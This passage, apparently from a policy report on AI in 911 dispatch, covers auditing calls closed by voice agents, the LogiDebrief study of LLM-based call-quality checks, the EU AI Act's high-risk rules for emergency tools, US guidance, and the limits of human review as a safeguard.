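### Calls that no dispatcher heard

Voice agents need a separate audit, because the crash callers in Craighead County could have counted as successfully handled. Random sampling is inefficient for finding such calls. In the earlier example, where three of 3,000 closed calls needed a dispatcher, reviewers would have to listen to about 1,900 calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three.

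A targeted search is likely to find more. Reviewers can start with closed calls where:

- the same number rang 911 within the next day;
- a crew later went to the same address;
- the caller hung up, fell silent or asked for a person;
- the transcript contains a word such as "blood" or "crash".

The centre should still check a small random sample, because a targeted search will miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. Only the random sample lets the centre estimate how common errors are.

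### Error reports and outages

Dispatchers will report more errors if reporting takes one click and the software automatically saves the audio, the output and the version number. Crews should be able to report errors too, because they are often the first to find that an address or a weapon warning was wrong.

When someone reports an error, staff have to establish what went wrong. In Nashville's AI training system, quality staff compared trainees' error reports with recordings and logs. Chen and Ma found that in 28.24% of the reports, trainees blamed the software for their own mistake. If developers had acted on every complaint, they would have weakened correct rules. But trainees did not do this in more than 70% of the reports, so a centre would be wrong to dismiss complaints as excuses. Dispatchers reporting a bad transcript may also lack the motive that trainees under assessment have to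 blame the software.

Centres also need to practise working without each tool, since outages can affect many calls, as they did in Copenhagen. The screen must make an outage obvious, or dispatchers may think no alert means the patient is not in cardiac arrest. A frozen transcript is worse than a blank one because it may still look current.

A voice agent outage also increases staff workload. If the agent normally resolves 30% of non-emergency calls, staff will get 43% more of them during an outage (100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43). A centre that has cut staff because of the agent may be unable to handle the extra calls. A regular drill, such as one shift a month without the tools, would test whether there are enough staff and whether newer dispatchers can take notes, reach an interpreter and question a caller unaided.

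### LogiDebrief

Centres review few calls because listening to them takes so much time. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in Nashville reviewed 3.32% of calls, at an average of 11.5 minutes each. The researchers' software checks finished calls against the centre's procedures, which they and the centre's quality staff turned into 2,215 formal rules.

They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. For example, the rule that a call-taker must ask for the address within the first three turns becomes:

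◇[0, 3] (call-taker asks for the address)

The symbol ◇ means "at some point in this period". Many rules also have preconditions. For example, the rule to tell the caller not to raise a bitten arm or leg applies only if the call is about an animal bite and the animal was a snake.

The software processes a transcript in three steps.

1. A language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about which services the call needs, what type of incident it is, and whether a life-saving procedure such as CPR applies.
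2. The software selects the rules whose preconditions are true, and asks the model whether the call-taker carried out each required action.
3. Fixed logic combines the answers and marks each item on the quality form "yes", "no", "refused" or "not applicable".

The language model judges only part of a call at a time. In preliminary tests of the usual approach, the success rate of Llama 3.2, a small model, fell from about 78% to 42% as the prompt grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens.

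Chen and colleagues compared the software's forms with those of human reviewers on 1,244 real calls. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Method | Items checked on every call | Items that depend on the call | Whole form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the form only | 41.6 | 52.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o with manuals and worked examples | 88.2 | 87.8 | 58.9 |
| LogiDebrief using Llama 3.2 | 81.3 | 88.6 | 58.8 |
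| LogiDebrief using GPT-4o | 95.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The formal rules clearly helped, but so did the stronger model. The last whole-form score is surprisingly high, because four independent items that are each right 95% of the time would all be right on only 81% of forms. Either the errors were concentrated in a few calls, or the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

Real calls are also an easy test in one respect, because professional call-takers seldom skip a step and a program that marked nearly everything "yes" would usually be right. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 13,200 artificial calls in which the call-taker knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. LogiDebrief with GPT-4o scored between 94% and 96% on these too, which is good evidence that it can detect omissions in clean text. However, language models wrote the calls, so they lacked the garbled passages of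 a real transcript. The scores also combine all four answers, so they do not show what share of actual mistakes the software caught.

The reported saving of 311.85 hours is probably too high. It assumes 11 minutes saved on each of the 1,701 calls that the software processed, but people also reviewed 1,244 of those. Counting only the 457 calls that the software analysed alone gives about 84 hours.

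LogiDebrief checks whether the call-taker followed procedure, not whether the record is true. If the call-taker asked about breathing and the transcript dropped "not" from the answer, the call would still pass. The map check can also miss errors, because it accepts two addresses that are close together and passes by default if the model extracts no address from the transcript.

Any centre that uses AI to audit AI will have this problem of shared errors if both models use the same transcript. LogiDebrief sends a check to a person when the model's confidence falls below 70%, but that figure is the model's own estimate, and language models tend to be overconfident. It would be better to use a different speech recogniser for the audit and have a person listen to a random sample of the calls that passed. Staff would then use the software to choose which other calls to hear, and the random sample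 to estimate how much the software missed.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many of these tools as high-risk. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), explains that the Act lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch responders or set their priority. The reason given in the Act's recitals is that such systems make decisions in situations that are critical for people's life, health and property.

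The European Commission's *Essential Services* page sorts some examples:

| Tool | Status under the emergency-call entry |
|---|---|
| Software that assigns urgency to 112 calls and routes responders | High-risk |
| A live assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Software that flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | High-risk |
| Transcription of poor-quality calls, including picking out keywords | Outside the entry |
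| Simulators for training | Outside the entry |

The exclusion of transcription from the high-risk category is hard to reconcile with the harm a wrong address can do. The Commission reasons that a transcript helps the call-taker evaluate the call but does not itself evaluate or classify it. However, picking out keywords to rank police calls by urgency is high-risk. A product that offers both functions could therefore become high-risk when someone switches on keyword ranking.

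The page does not give an example of a summary or translation of an emergency call. The Commission exempts an AI summary of an interview with a welfare benefits applicant if the case handler was present and can check the summary. A supplier might claim the same exemption for call summaries. A dispatcher also hears the call, but has far less opportunity to check the summary, and the crew who read it were not on the call.

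Article 13 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may fail. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and disregarding or overriding an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these rules had applied to the Ohio translation service as a high-risk system, the supplier would have had to give staff some information about its accuracy.

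These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the high-risk systems on this list from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most emergency centres are public bodies, so a tool that a centre installs in 2027 could operate for almost three years before the duties apply to it. Suppliers may also delay major improvements to keep the exemption for unchanged designs.

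Suppliers of AI tools and the organisations that use them must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the tool is high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The boundaries may still change. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which include a separate section on emergency calls, date from May 2026.

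### Guidance in the United States

American centres have more advice than binding rules. NENA and APCO International published a joint standard for quality assurance programmes in 2015, years before language models reached dispatch. APCO has been working on a best-practice standard for AI since October 2025. APCO's *AI Resources for ECCs and Public Safety Telecommunicators* directs members to magazine articles such as "AI at the Console: Reinforcement, Not Replacement". These articles can inform a centre's policy, but they do not include a test that a product must pass.

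States are legislating quickly, though mostly about AI in general. NEMSIS's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI in EMS* counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. Its example of a measure specific to emergency medicine is New York's EMS Advisory 26-01 (31 March 2026) on generative AI, which the state's EMS council sent to ambulance agency administrators. A 911 centre could borrow from the advisory, though it is not a rule for dispatch.

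The Policing Project addresses 911 centres, though it mainly wants to send fewer police officers to calls that other responders could handle. It recommends pilots, thorough staff training, and written policies on who may see callers' data. It also says centres should keep stored addresses and medical details up to date and should not pass sensitive information to police investigators. It opposes using caller profiles, such as a history of mental illness, to score how dangerous someone is. That would be an especially bad use of an opaque score, because a dispatcher who saw only "high risk" could not tell that it came from an old diagnosis.

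The Policing Project also holds that a person should always make the final decision about sending alternative responders. Ramos, Intrado and many suppliers rely on the same principle.

### Whether "a human decides" is a safeguard

The principle protects callers only when the person has time to check the output, evidence from outside the tool to check it against, and another course of action if the output seems doubtful.

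| Situation | What the person can check | Value of the human decision |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher who heard the caller sees a wrong address | Memory of the call, the caller, the phone's location | High, if they look |
| A cardiac arrest alert appears during a call | The caller's answer to a question about breathing | High, because the check takes seconds |
| A dispatcher reads a fluent mistranslation from Nepali | The phone's location, and little else | Low until an interpreter joins |
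| A crew reads "armed with knife" in a summary | Nothing before arrival, unless they ask | Low |
| A voice agent closes a call | Nothing, because nobody is involved | None |

In the third and fourth situations a person decides, but almost entirely on the basis of what the software wrote. An "approve" button would change who is responsible without giving that person any more information. NASEMSO's guidance that AI errors never absolve clinicians has the same weakness if a centre applies it to dispatchers, because it gives them a strong motive to check the output, which helps only where checking is possible.

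A good argument for keeping dispatchers in charge is that they notice things no designer anticipated, such as a caller who sounds as if someone is listening. Letting software act alone would lose this ability. But the argument does not justify counting dispatchers as a safeguard against errors they cannot see.

In its emergency examples, the European Commission similarly treats a system that flags life-threatening calls in a queue as high-risk, even though the human call-taker still makes the decision.

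A centre can measure how many of a tool's errors its dispatchers catch by having trainers plant wrong addresses, missing negations and invented weapons among correct outputs in simulated calls, run at the normal pace of work. If dispatchers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, human review removes about 40% of such errors. A tool that is wrong on 4% of calls would then still be wrong on 2.4% after review. The centre could repeat the exercise with the phone's location or the caller's exact words on the screen to see whether dispatchers catch more.
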